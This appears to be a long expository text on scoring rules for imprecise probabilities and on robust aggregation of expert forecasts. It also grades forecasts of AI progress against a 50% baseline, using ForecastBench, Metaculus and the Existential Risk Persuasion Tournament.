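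1. Someone who cannot rule out any chance should report "0 to 1". Chances of 0 and 1 are in their set, so this report must lose no more than "0.30" if the event happens, and no more if it does not.
2. Someone who is sure of 0.30 must expect to lose no more by reporting "0.30" than by reporting "0 to 1".
3. Both conditions can hold only if the two reports have exactly the same loss in both outcomes.

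The same steps apply to every report that includes a chance strictly between 0 and 1, so anyone who pays for ranges under such a rule pays a flat fee.

This condition is very demanding, because it requires honesty to be at least as good under every probability in the set. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved a result in 2012 that requires less, and *Scoring imprecise credences*, by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, generalises it slightly. The paper assumes that inaccuracy is a number that depends only on the belief and the truth, and that it changes continuously as the ends of a range move. It also assumes that a rational person considers only their own belief rational, and that if a belief is rational for someone, so is any other that is at least as accurate whatever the truth. These assumptions cannot all hold if beliefs can be ranges.

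If two different ranges have the same loss when the event happens, the first must do at least as well as the second, or the second at least as well as the first, whatever happens. A person who held the range that does no better would then have to accept the other as rational too. Different ranges must therefore have different losses if the event happens. But the ends of a range can move in a loop, from [0.2, 0.6] to [0.3, 0.6], then to [0.3, 0.7], [0.2, 0.7] and back to [0.2, 0.6]. Along the loop, the loss if the event happens changes continuously and returns to its starting value, so it must be the same for two different ranges, which contradicts the requirement. Brier loss and log loss avoid this problem because a single probability has only one number to move, so it can't return to its starting point without passing through the same values again.

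### Which assumption to give up

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler suggest that people should consider their own belief rational but not necessarily the only rational one. Many scoring rules are compatible with this, but any that also meet a few more plausible conditions score a range as if it were some single number inside it. A rule that uses the midpoint, for example, gives the range [0.02, 0.30] the same loss as 0.16, and [0, 1] the same loss as 0.5. Miriam Schoenfield proved a related theorem with stronger assumptions about rationality and weaker ones about inaccuracy, and concluded that accuracy never gives anyone a reason to prefer a range to a single credence.

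Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree, but do not think this counts against ranges. In their view, a range represents the quality of a person's evidence, which is different from accuracy. A historian who knows that President Chester Arthur had mutton chops is no more accurate on this point than someone who believes every nineteenth-century president had them. This is a reasonable defence of holding a range, but it doesn't help a council that wants to pay people for revealing one.

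James Joyce would instead give up the assumption that the inaccuracy of a range is a single number. If the volcano erupts, the Brier loss of the range [0.02, 0.30] would be every number from 0.49 to 0.96. A rival who reported 0.16 would have a loss of 0.71, which is inside that interval, so nobody could say which forecast was better. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that the same reasoning applies to people with precise credences about several topics. Someone who is right about Seattle's weather and wrong about German geography also has no single degree of accuracy, unless we decide how much each topic matters.

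Jason Konek is more optimistic about scoring ranges. In *IP Scoring Rules* (2019), he argues that theories of imprecise probability need the kind of justification from accuracy that scoring rules provide for single credences. According to Singh and colleagues, he treats the lack of an exact equivalent to strict propriety as a natural feature of imprecision, and has developed a family of rules based on the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. He can therefore accept the impossibility theorems and still use accuracy to evaluate ranges. But the rules vary with the weights, so a range's score depends on an attitude to risk as well as on the range and the outcome.

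### Paying for decisions

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue that nobody can evaluate a range of probabilities without knowing what it is for. They assume that the user of a forecast picks the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the range, and they score the forecast by the loss from that action. To combine the scores from many cases, they take the worst average over a set of probabilities that describes where the data come from. This set could represent real variation rather than ignorance, such as a run of coins with different biases or several groups of patients with different risks.

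Suppose evacuating the town costs 2, and failing to evacuate before an eruption costs 10. If the forecast is 0.30, staying has an expected loss of 3, so the council evacuates. The range [0.02, 0.30] has the same worst case and leads to the same decision, so the two forecasts get the same score. Now suppose a film company can spend 1 on cameras that will earn 10 if the volcano erupts. If the forecast is 0.30, the company expects to gain 2 and buys the cameras. If the forecast is the whole range, the expected loss at the lower end is 0.8, so a company that decides by the worst case does not buy them.

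The council needs only the upper end of the range and the company only the lower end. This illustrates Fröhlich and Williamson's conclusion that a single probability can be enough for a known decision, but a forecaster who doesn't know how people will use the forecast may need to provide a range. They also find that the best-scoring forecast need not be calibrated. If 100 volcanoes have chances of erupting spread evenly from 0.02 to 0.30, a worst-case forecaster may report 0.30 for all of them, although only about 16 are likely to erupt.

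This method still does not make honesty strictly best, because different ranges can lead to the same action. Singh and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond worst-case decisions. In their setup, the decision maker tells the forecaster in advance how the probabilities in the range will be combined, then pays the forecaster a share of the benefit from the decision. No fixed way of combining them makes honesty strictly best if it respects unanimity, meaning that it prefers one action to another whenever every probability in the range does. For instance, if the decision maker always uses the midpoint, [0.02, 0.30] and [0.10, 0.22] lead to the same action and the same payment.

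Their solution is for the decision maker to draw the method at random after receiving the report. For a yes/no event, the decision maker can draw a weight λ between 0 and 1 and act on the probability

λ × (lower end) + (1 − λ) × (upper end).

The forecaster knows how the decision maker will draw λ but not which value will come up. Singh and colleagues assume that the forecaster uses the same λ to evaluate their own prospects, applying it to the true ends of their range. If the forecaster is paid according to Brier loss and every λ is equally likely, a report with errors of x in the lower end and y in the upper end has an expected extra loss of (x² + xy + y²)/3, which is zero only if the forecaster reports both ends truthfully.

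| Report when the true range is 0.02 to 0.30 | Expected extra loss |
|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.007 |
| 0.30 | 0.026 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.159 |

This avoids the impossibility theorems because the forecaster no longer has to compare reports under a set of probabilities. Once the decision maker supplies λ, the forecaster has a single probability for each draw, and ordinary strict propriety applies. The payments must also vary with the probability, as Brier loss does. If they depend only on whether the council evacuates, small changes to the range usually don't affect them.

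The assumption that the forecaster adopts λ is strong. When λ = 0.5, the second volcanologist has to evaluate the payment as if the chance of an eruption were 0.16, although they have no reason to believe this. A volcanologist who still guards against the worst case will report 0.30 for both ends, because this guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.21, while an honest report could have an expected loss as high as 0.236. The random draw therefore works for people who are undecided and willing to follow someone else's weights. It does not work for people who already have a firm worst-case rule, for whom an extra payment for the event works better.

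### What "fifty-fifty" can mean

People also say 50% when nobody is scoring them. In survey research, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues found unusually many answers of exactly 50%. They attributed much of the excess to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people often use to mean they don't know. The excess was smaller when the questionnaire showed a numerical scale from 0% to 100% than when people could answer however they liked.

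People who answer 50% because they have no idea distort a group's average most when the event is rare. If 80 people in 100 say that an event has a 2% chance and the other 20 say 50%, the average is 11.6%. Someone who reads this average as the group's belief will think the event is almost six times as likely as most of the group does.

An experimenter who scores everyone by Brier loss or log loss gets a report of 0.5 both from people who believe the chance is one half and from worst-case forecasters with no evidence. To tell the two kinds apart, Chambers and colleagues suggest giving different groups different scoring rules. People who believe the chance is one half would report 0.5 in every group, but worst-case forecasters would report 0.368 under the 1/e rule, or 0.2 under Brier loss with a bonus of 0.6 if the event happens.

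Neither change would distinguish people who say "fifty-fifty" out of habit, ignoring the scoring rule, from people who believe the chance is one half, because both would give the same answer in every group. The experimenter could separate them by asking everyone who answers 50% whether they think the event is as likely as not or don't know how likely it is.

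## Combining several forecasts without a prior

A council that asks several experts about the same volcano has to combine their answers into one probability. Neyman and Roughgarden describe a meteorologist with the same problem, who has to tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. Three weather models that the meteorologist trusts equally give 10%, 25% and 70%. If the meteorologist had a prior and knew how the models' errors were related, they could condition on all three numbers. Without that knowledge, they can still guard against the worst case, but they first have to decide what the guarantee should cover.

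### A pooling method for each scoring rule

One aim is to do better than a model picked at random, whether or not the hurricane hits. The three models have an average Brier loss of 0.4875 if it hits and 0.1875 if it misses. The meteorologist's gain in each case is the models' average loss minus their own, and they want the smaller of the two gains to be as large as possible.

| Report | Brier gain if it hits | Brier gain if it misses | Log gain if it hits | Log gain if it misses |
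|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.307 | 0.007 | 0.094 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| 0.35 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.299 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.238 | −0.063 | 0.655 | −0.161 |

Under Brier loss the best report is 0.35, the average of the three models' probabilities. Under log loss it is about 0.307, which comes from averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The models have log-odds of −2.20, −1.10 and 0.85, with an average of −0.82. If the hurricane misses, a report of 0.5, the minimax credence for someone with no models, does worse than a model picked at random does on average.

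Both answers come from a general method that Neyman and Roughgarden call quasi-arithmetic pooling. The meteorologist takes the slope of the rule's entropy curve at each forecast, averages the slopes (with weights, if some experts deserve more trust), and reports the probability at which the curve has that average slope. For Brier loss the slope is 1 − 2p, so the method averages the probabilities. For log loss the slope is the negative log-odds, so it averages the log-odds.

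Their theorem is that this report has the largest guaranteed gain, that no other report matches it, and that the gain is the same whatever happens. For a yes/no question, the proof has four steps:

1. The tangent to the entropy curve at each expert's forecast gives that expert's two possible losses. The average of these tangents is a straight line whose heights at p = 1 and p = 0 are the experts' average losses.
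2. The curve is concave, so the average line never falls below it. Slide the line down, keeping its slope, until it touches the curve. It touches at the pooled forecast, where the curve has the same slope, and is now the tangent there.
3. The line has dropped by the same amount at both ends. This drop is the gain, so the gain is equal in both outcomes.
4. Subtracting the experts' losses, like subtracting a baseline's, leaves the scoring rule strictly proper. The pooled forecast has the same adjusted loss in both outcomes, and by the equal-loss theorem it is the only minimax report.

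For Brier loss, the gain is the variance of the forecasts, which is 0.065 here. It grows as the experts disagree more and is zero if they all agree.

The construction requires a forecast at which the slope equals the average of the experts' slopes. On a yes/no question with a continuous rule, one always exists, because the slope takes every value between the experts' slopes. With three or more outcomes, the curve becomes a surface that slopes in several directions, and the average combination of slopes may not occur anywhere on it. The original theorem therefore requires the set of combinations that do occur to be convex, which holds for Brier loss and log loss. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, removes this requirement by allowing the pooled forecast to give some outcomes a probability of zero. The gain is then the same for every outcome with a positive probability,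 and at least as large for the others.

Asymmetric rules again make the pooled forecast depend on how the question is worded. Under the 1/e rule the slope is −ln p − 1, so the pooled forecast is the geometric mean of the three probabilities, or 0.260. If the governor asks instead whether the hurricane will miss Miami, the models' probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.3 pool to 0.587, which implies a 0.413 chance of a hit.

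The guarantee holds whatever the true chance is, which is an advantage over the interval rule. The volcanologist whose two models gave 0.02 and 0.30 could pool them, reporting 0.16 under Brier loss or 0.086 under log loss. Either report is sure to beat the models' average loss, even if both models leave out rising magma. But if both models are bad, the pooled forecast can beat their average and still be bad.

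The choice of weights can also matter a great deal, and a forecaster with no record of the experts has little basis for choosing them. For a series of questions, Neyman and Roughgarden show how to adjust the weights after each outcome, though this doesn't help with the first question. For bounded scoring rules that meet their condition, such as Brier loss, the average shortfall against the best fixed weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T questions.

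### Experts with unknown evidence

On a yes/no question, a pooled forecast of this kind always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so when the experts agree, it equals their shared forecast. That forecast can be wrong even if every expert has reasoned correctly. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which rain has a prior probability of 30%, and two forecasters each receive a separate clue that either lowers this to 10% or raises it to 50%. If both say 50%, each has found evidence of rain that the other lacks, and the correct probability is 70%.

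*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) takes a worst-case approach to this problem. In its model, experts share a prior, and each reports a probability after conditioning on private evidence. An aggregator sees the reports but knows neither the prior nor how the experts' evidence is related. The benchmark is an omniscient forecaster who knows both and sees all the evidence. Under Brier loss, the aggregator's regret against this benchmark is the average squared distance between their forecasts. The aggregator chooses the rule for combining reports that minimizes worst-case regret.

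*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives the best known bounds for two experts. Where the table shows a range, the smallest achievable worst-case regret lies between the two figures. The "state" is whatever the experts have evidence about. It is the event itself if the aggregator knows the state space, and otherwise an underlying condition, such as the weather pattern, that makes the event more or less likely by an unknown amount.

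| What the aggregator assumes about the evidence | Known state space | Unknown state space |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One expert has all the other's evidence and more | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| The experts' evidence is conditionally independent | 0.0225 to 0.0226 | 0.0234 to 0.0255 |

An aggregator who assumes nothing can achieve 0.25 by answering 1/2 every time. To see why no rule guarantees less, suppose two people each toss a fair coin in private, and the event is that the coins land differently. Neither coin alone helps predict the event, so both people report 1/2. The omniscient forecaster sees both coins and is always right. The aggregator sees two reports of 1/2 every time, so no answer has an expected loss below 0.25.

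Knowing the coins gives the benchmark an advantage, since nobody could work them out from those reports. Arieli and colleagues prove that the bound is still 0.25 without this advantage, when the benchmark sees only the reports and knows how the evidence works. They alter the probabilities slightly, so that each report is just above or just below 1/2. In one version of the example, two reports on the same side of 1/2 mean that the event will happen, and in another they mean that it won't. Someone who knows which version applies is always right, but the aggregator doesn't know and can do hardly any better than answering 1/2.

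Copying one expert and averaging the experts' reports are also minimax, so this result is not a reason to ignore experts. An expert who conditions correctly and reports x has an expected Brier loss of x(1 − x), which is never above 0.25. Copying one expert therefore guarantees a regret of at most 0.25, and it does better than always answering 1/2 unless that expert always says 1/2 too. Averaging is at least as good as copying an expert chosen at random, so it has the same guarantee. Both guarantees depend on the experts being as competent as the model assumes. If they may be badly wrong, always answering 1/2 is the only one of the three rules that still guarantees a loss of 0.25.

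### What independence buys

Two experts have conditionally independent evidence if, for someone who already knew the state, one expert's evidence would be no guide to the other's. When the state is the event itself, the correct way to combine their reports is then

combined odds = (first expert's odds × second expert's odds) / prior odds,

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). Each expert's odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of that expert's evidence, so the product of the two includes the prior twice and the division removes one copy. In the rain example, both experts have odds of 1 and the prior odds are 3/7, which gives combined odds of 7/3, or 70%.

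With independence, the prior is therefore the only number the aggregator lacks, and the lower bound of 0.0225 comes from not knowing it. Suppose the prior is either 0.19 or 0.81. If it is 0.19, each expert's evidence moves them to 0 or 0.5. If it is 0.81, the evidence moves them to 0.5 or 1. Two reports of 0.5 then mean a probability of 0.81 if the prior is 0.19, because both experts have moved up, and 0.19 if the prior is 0.81, because both have moved down. An aggregator who can't tell which prior is right does best to say 0.5, which is wrong by 0.31 either way. Both experts say 0.5 about 24% of the time, so the average squared error is 0.236 × 0.31², or about 0.0225.

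Several simple rules come fairly close to this bound.

| Rule for combining two reports | Worst regret, known state space | Worst regret, unknown state space |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Apply the formula with the average report as the prior | 0.0260 | 0.0311 |
| Add the log-odds and multiply by a constant | 0.0226 (constant 0.517) | 0.0255 (constant 0.585) |

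Averaging does badly if one expert knows nothing and says 0.5 while the other knows the answer. The average is then 0.25 or 0.75, when it should be 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues reached 0.0226 by numerically solving the game between the aggregator and Nature. Chen and colleagues later matched this with the one-line rule at the bottom of the table.

With a constant of exactly 0.5, that rule is the log-odds pooling from the hurricane example. An aggregator scored by Brier loss should therefore average probabilities to beat a random expert, but nearly average log-odds to limit regret against an omniscient one. The difference is large when one expert is much more confident than the other. For reports of 0.5 and 0.99, averaging gives 0.745 and the log-odds rule gives 0.915.

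An unknown state space makes the problem harder because the aggregator can't tell how strong the evidence behind a report is. Chen and colleagues describe a clinician who combines an AI system's risk score with a specialist's judgment. Both have evidence about whether the patient belongs to a low-risk or a high-risk group, but the clinician doesn't know the risk in either group. Suppose the groups are equally common and both reports are 5/6. If the groups' risks are 0 and 5/6, the patient is certainly in the high-risk group and the correct combined forecast is 5/6. If the risks are 1/6 and 1, the correct forecast is 0.95.

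A record of each expert's past forecasts can help, even without the outcomes. The forecasts of an expert who conditions correctly average out to the prior, so an aggregator can estimate the prior from a long record. This reduces the regret to zero if the experts' evidence is independent and the state space is known. If the evidence is unrestricted, the worst-case regret is still 0.25.

Consulting more experts does not replace the missing prior. Suppose that three quarters of a very large group say 75% and the rest say 25%. If the prior was 50%, we should expect this split when the event is going to happen. If the prior was 70%, we should expect it when the event is *not* going to happen, since otherwise about 96% of the group would say 75%. The omniscient forecaster is almost certain in both cases, but the aggregator can't tell which prior is correct. Arieli and colleagues extend this example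 to prove that with n independent experts the worst-case regret is at least 0.25 − 3√(ln n/n). This bound is close to zero for 1,000 experts and about 0.16 for 10,000, so it is only informative for large groups.

### Experts who share sources

Experts with independent evidence can still agree often, because good evidence points them all towards the truth. Independence rules out a common source of error. Suppose both rain forecasters moved from 30% to 50% after looking at the same satellite image. The second report adds nothing to the first, so the correct probability is 50%. An aggregator who knew the prior and assumed independence would say 70%.

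Most real experts on a topic read the same papers and use much of the same data, so they probably don't meet the condition. The bounds for an unknown state space cover the case where both of the clinician's sources respond to the patient's risk group, but not the case where a faulty blood test misleads both. If one expert has seen everything the other has, the aggregator can still guarantee 0.0225 by giving more weight to the report further from 1/2. Arieli and colleagues weight each report x by 1/(x(1 − x)), or by the square root of this if the reports are more than 0.4 apart, so reports of 0.5 and 0.8 combine to 0.68. This guarantee doesn't cover the more usual case, in which experts share some evidence and each have some of their own.

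Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, use a weaker assumption that allows the experts' evidence to overlap partially. They assume, roughly, that each additional expert's evidence improves an estimate less when the other experts' evidence is already known. They study estimates of quantities such as economic growth, under squared error, and measure the share of the possible improvement over the prior that a rule guarantees. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20% and averaging guarantees about 34%. No rule that uses only the reports can guarantee more than 36%, but an aggregator who knows the prior can guarantee 41% by moving the average further away from it, which forecasters call extremizing. For large groups, they recommend multiplying the average's distance from the prior by about 1.7.

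The aggregator can also ask one expert to predict another's report. In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) consider experts who each know one private fact and one fact they all share. Suppose two engineers estimate how far a river will rise above its usual level, which is the sum of three independent effects that each average zero. Both know that rain upstream will add 3 metres. The first also knows that a dam release will add 1 metre, and the second knows that a diversion will take away 2. They report 4 and 1. The correct answer is 2, but an aggregator who sees only the reports can't tell how much of each comes from shared knowledge. Asked to predict the second engineer's report, the first says 3, because the rain is the only part of that report the first knows about and the rest averages zero. Subtracting this prediction from the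 sum of the two reports gives 4 + 1 − 3 = 2.

In this model, asking each expert one well-chosen question is always enough to recover everything the group knows. An aggregator limited to d questions for n experts may miss a share of 1 − d/n of that knowledge. The engineers have to know what kinds of information their colleagues have, a requirement that is hard to meet outside a small profession.

A long series of forecasts can reveal shared evidence without any extra questions. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, assume only that each forecaster is calibrated, so that it rains on a third of the days when they say 1/3. In their example, two forecasters give these probabilities of rain over a season:

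| Part of the season | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Actual frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The aggregator can work out the last column without seeing the weather. The second forecaster says 2/3 only in the first third of the days, so it must rain on 2/3 of them. The first forecaster says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on 1/3 of those days overall. This means it never rains in the middle third. Both forecasters say 1/3 on those days, so any average of their forecasts is also 1/3, but the correct probability is zero.

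Calibration usually leaves many frequencies possible. Guo, Li and Mu choose the action with the best guaranteed result over all of them. Linear programming can find this action. The governor of Florida can't use this method for a single hurricane, because it needs a long record of how often each combination of forecasts occurs.

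## Forecasting AI capabilities

People have been forecasting AI progress for years, and the outcomes of many of those forecasts are now known. Their losses can be compared with those of the minimax credence of 0.5, which guarantees a loss of 0.25 (Brier) or ln 2, about 0.693 (log), on every question. Anyone with a higher average loss over a fair sample of questions would have done better by answering 0.5 every time, which requires no knowledge of AI.

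### A score of zero for 50%

Forecasting sites already use this comparison. On Metaculus, the Baseline score measures a forecast against one that treats all outcomes alike. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, 50% on a yes/no question scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores +100, so here higher is better. The score is a rescaled log loss:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 − log loss / ln 2).

A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Any forecast other than 50% risks a score below zero. The lowest possible score is −897, because Metaculus accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. Rescaling the scores doesn't change which forecast is minimax.

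Metaculus gives a score of zero for the time before a person's first forecast. Someone who skips a question therefore gets the same Baseline score, zero, as someone who gives the minimax forecast of 50% throughout.

With N possible answers, the baseline is 1/N for each. For a date or a quantity, the baseline spreads probability evenly over the question's range. The question writer therefore partly determines the baseline by choosing how to divide the possibilities. Metaculus calls the flat baseline "pretty easy to beat". As of November 2023, the median Baseline score on yes/no questions was +17, equivalent to giving the correct answer 56% every time. Time without a forecast scores zero, which pulls this figure towards zero.

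Metaculus tournaments instead use the Peer score, which compares a person's log loss with the average log loss of the other forecasters. A forecast of 50% can then score far below zero. By Neyman and Roughgarden's pooling theorem, the minimax report for someone who could see all the other forecasts would be the probability whose log-odds are the average of the others' log-odds. Its Peer score would never be negative. Metaculus hides the community's forecast at first on many tournament questions so that people can't copy it.

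ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses Brier loss. Each round has 500 yes/no questions. Half are about public data series, such as inflation expectations, and half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. Since March 2026, the benchmark has reported a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

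(1 − √Brier loss) × 100%.

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues originally described the index as strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after a reader objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the distance |x − q|, and that distance is not a proper score. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as average Brier loss does.

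### Models, superforecasters and the public

The benchmark's human experts are superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier geopolitical tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier loss of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The superforecasters' loss was 68% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year as models overtook it.

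By early 2026, superforecasters had a Brier Index of 70.6 and the best models had 67.9. In July, superforecasters had 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with them that month.

The questions from markets and forecasting sites are closer to the problem of a forecaster without a prior, because many concern one-off events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the results for these questions as of August 2026. The last column converts each index back to a Brier loss, which the benchmark adjusts for question difficulty.

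| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the market price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the market price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the market price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Best AI system (Cassi) | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Models that had neither the market price nor any tools barely beat the constant 50% forecaster. With the price, they did much better, but still worse than if they had copied it. Cassi's system searches for current information and combines several models, so the low score of 51.5 reflects the models' lack of information and tools as well as their reasoning.

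The difficulty adjustment also changes the minimax credence. For market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market price's Brier loss from the forecaster's, so the minimax report is the price itself, as it would be for any built-in baseline. Copying the price is therefore the cautious strategy, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Those prices were ten days older than the ones used in the adjustment, so copying them only approximates the minimax report. Of 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of tests.

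The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison with 50%. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from those that current models answer. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, adds in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that with so many systems entered, one may beat the human score by chance. A contest in which humans and bots answer the same questions avoids the mismatch in questions. In summer 2026, ten professional Metaculus forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, but Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

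### Confident forecasts that missed

These scores cover questions on all sorts of topics. Forecasts about AI itself have a worse record.

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Four concerned AI: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to each actual outcome. The losses below are calculated by treating each outcome as a yes/no event.

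| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier loss | Log loss | Experts | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.823 | 2.375 | 21.4% | 0.618 | 1.542 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.861 | 2.631 | 25% | 0.563 | 1.386 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.638 | 1.604 | 43.5% | 0.319 | 0.832 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.772 | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.453 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.819 | 2.596 | 24.6% | 0.584 | 1.553 |

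All eight forecasts had a higher Brier loss than a forecast of 0.5, which always has a loss of 0.25. The superforecasters' average loss was more than three times that baseline, and the experts' was more than twice it.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in mathematics research. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the problem about the equations of fluid flow. In November, a mathematician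 at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026, *The Wire*).

The 5% forecast has a Brier loss of 0.903 and a log loss of 2.996. Todd's own forecast, 7% by the end of 2027, has losses of 0.865 and 2.659.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts and superforecasters new questions. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports answers of 81% for the most optimistic quarter of experts and 30% for the least optimistic quarter. If the 2026 proofs count as a yes, those forecasts have Brier losses of 0.036 and 0.49.

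Many LEAP questions ask for a quantity instead of a probability. Todd, who is on the panel, compares some of these forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most panellists) | reached in April 2026 |
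| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |

We can't compare a median forecast with the minimax loss of 0.25 in the same way. A forecaster whose median is 3 hours gives a 50% chance that the answer will be higher, so their loss on that yes/no question is 0.25 whatever the outcome. Medians can still show a bias if outcomes keep falling on the same side of them, as they do here. But the five measures largely reflect the same progress, so their errors are much weaker evidence of bias than five independent errors would be.

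### Surprising questions favour the baseline

Todd and Alexander discuss these forecasts because they were surprisingly wrong. Choosing questions for that reason favours the 50% baseline and would make even a perfect forecaster look bad. Suppose someone correctly gives a 5% chance to each of 100 independent events. About five will happen, and the forecaster's Brier loss on each of those will be 0.903. The expected average loss over all 100 is 0.0475, about a fifth of the baseline's.

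The four AI outcomes in the tournament should be interpreted with the same caution. To make up their losses relative to always forecasting 50%, the superforecasters would have needed ten more forecasts of 9.7% on events that did not happen, or 13 under log loss. The tournament asked about many unlikely events that did not happen. Across all 38 resolved questions, the superforecasters and experts easily outperformed a sample of the educated public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

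Other collections contain forecasts that were too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most publicized predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had been settled, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. A forecaster who had given each of the five a 90% probability would have had an average Brier loss of 0.65.

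The yearly *State of AI Report* also makes bold predictions and grades them a year later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that of the latest ten, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. The predictions don't come with probabilities. If we count the partly right ones as right, a reader who had been certain of all ten would have an infinite log loss and a Brier loss of 0.3, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

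*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measures they could track had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

A list of questions fixed in advance gives a fairer test. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, from writing high school essays to folding laundry. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the researchers as a group had been "just right" about the overall pace. The evidence against confident AI forecasts is therefore strongest for the last few years and for benchmarks and mathematics, and it does not justify answering 50% to every question about AI.

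### Weak priors for arrival dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has never arrived, but a forecaster can still estimate its probability from the number of years without it. They can apply Laplace's rule, treating each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial. After n years without AGI, the rule gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) that it will arrive within the next m years. At the end of 2020, after 65 years without AGI, the rule gave a probability of 16/82, or 19.5%, that it would arrive by the end of 2036.

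The rule's weakness is its starting point. Before any trials, it gives success a 1/2 chance in the first year, which is the minimax credence, and a 10/11 chance within the first ten years. Few people in 1956 would have had good reason to be so confident. Counting months instead of years makes this worse, raising the chance of success in the first year to 12/13.

Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil's *A Time-Invariant Version of Laplace's Rule* (2022) avoids the choice between months and years. It assumes that the event occurs at a constant but unknown rate. With a flat prior over the rate, the chance that an event which has not happened in T years will happen in the next t years is

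t / (T + t).

For AGI within 16 years of the end of 2020, this gives a probability of 16/81, or 19.8%. The result still depends on the year from which research is counted. If it is counted from deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, only nine years precede the forecast, and the probability is 16/25, or 64%.

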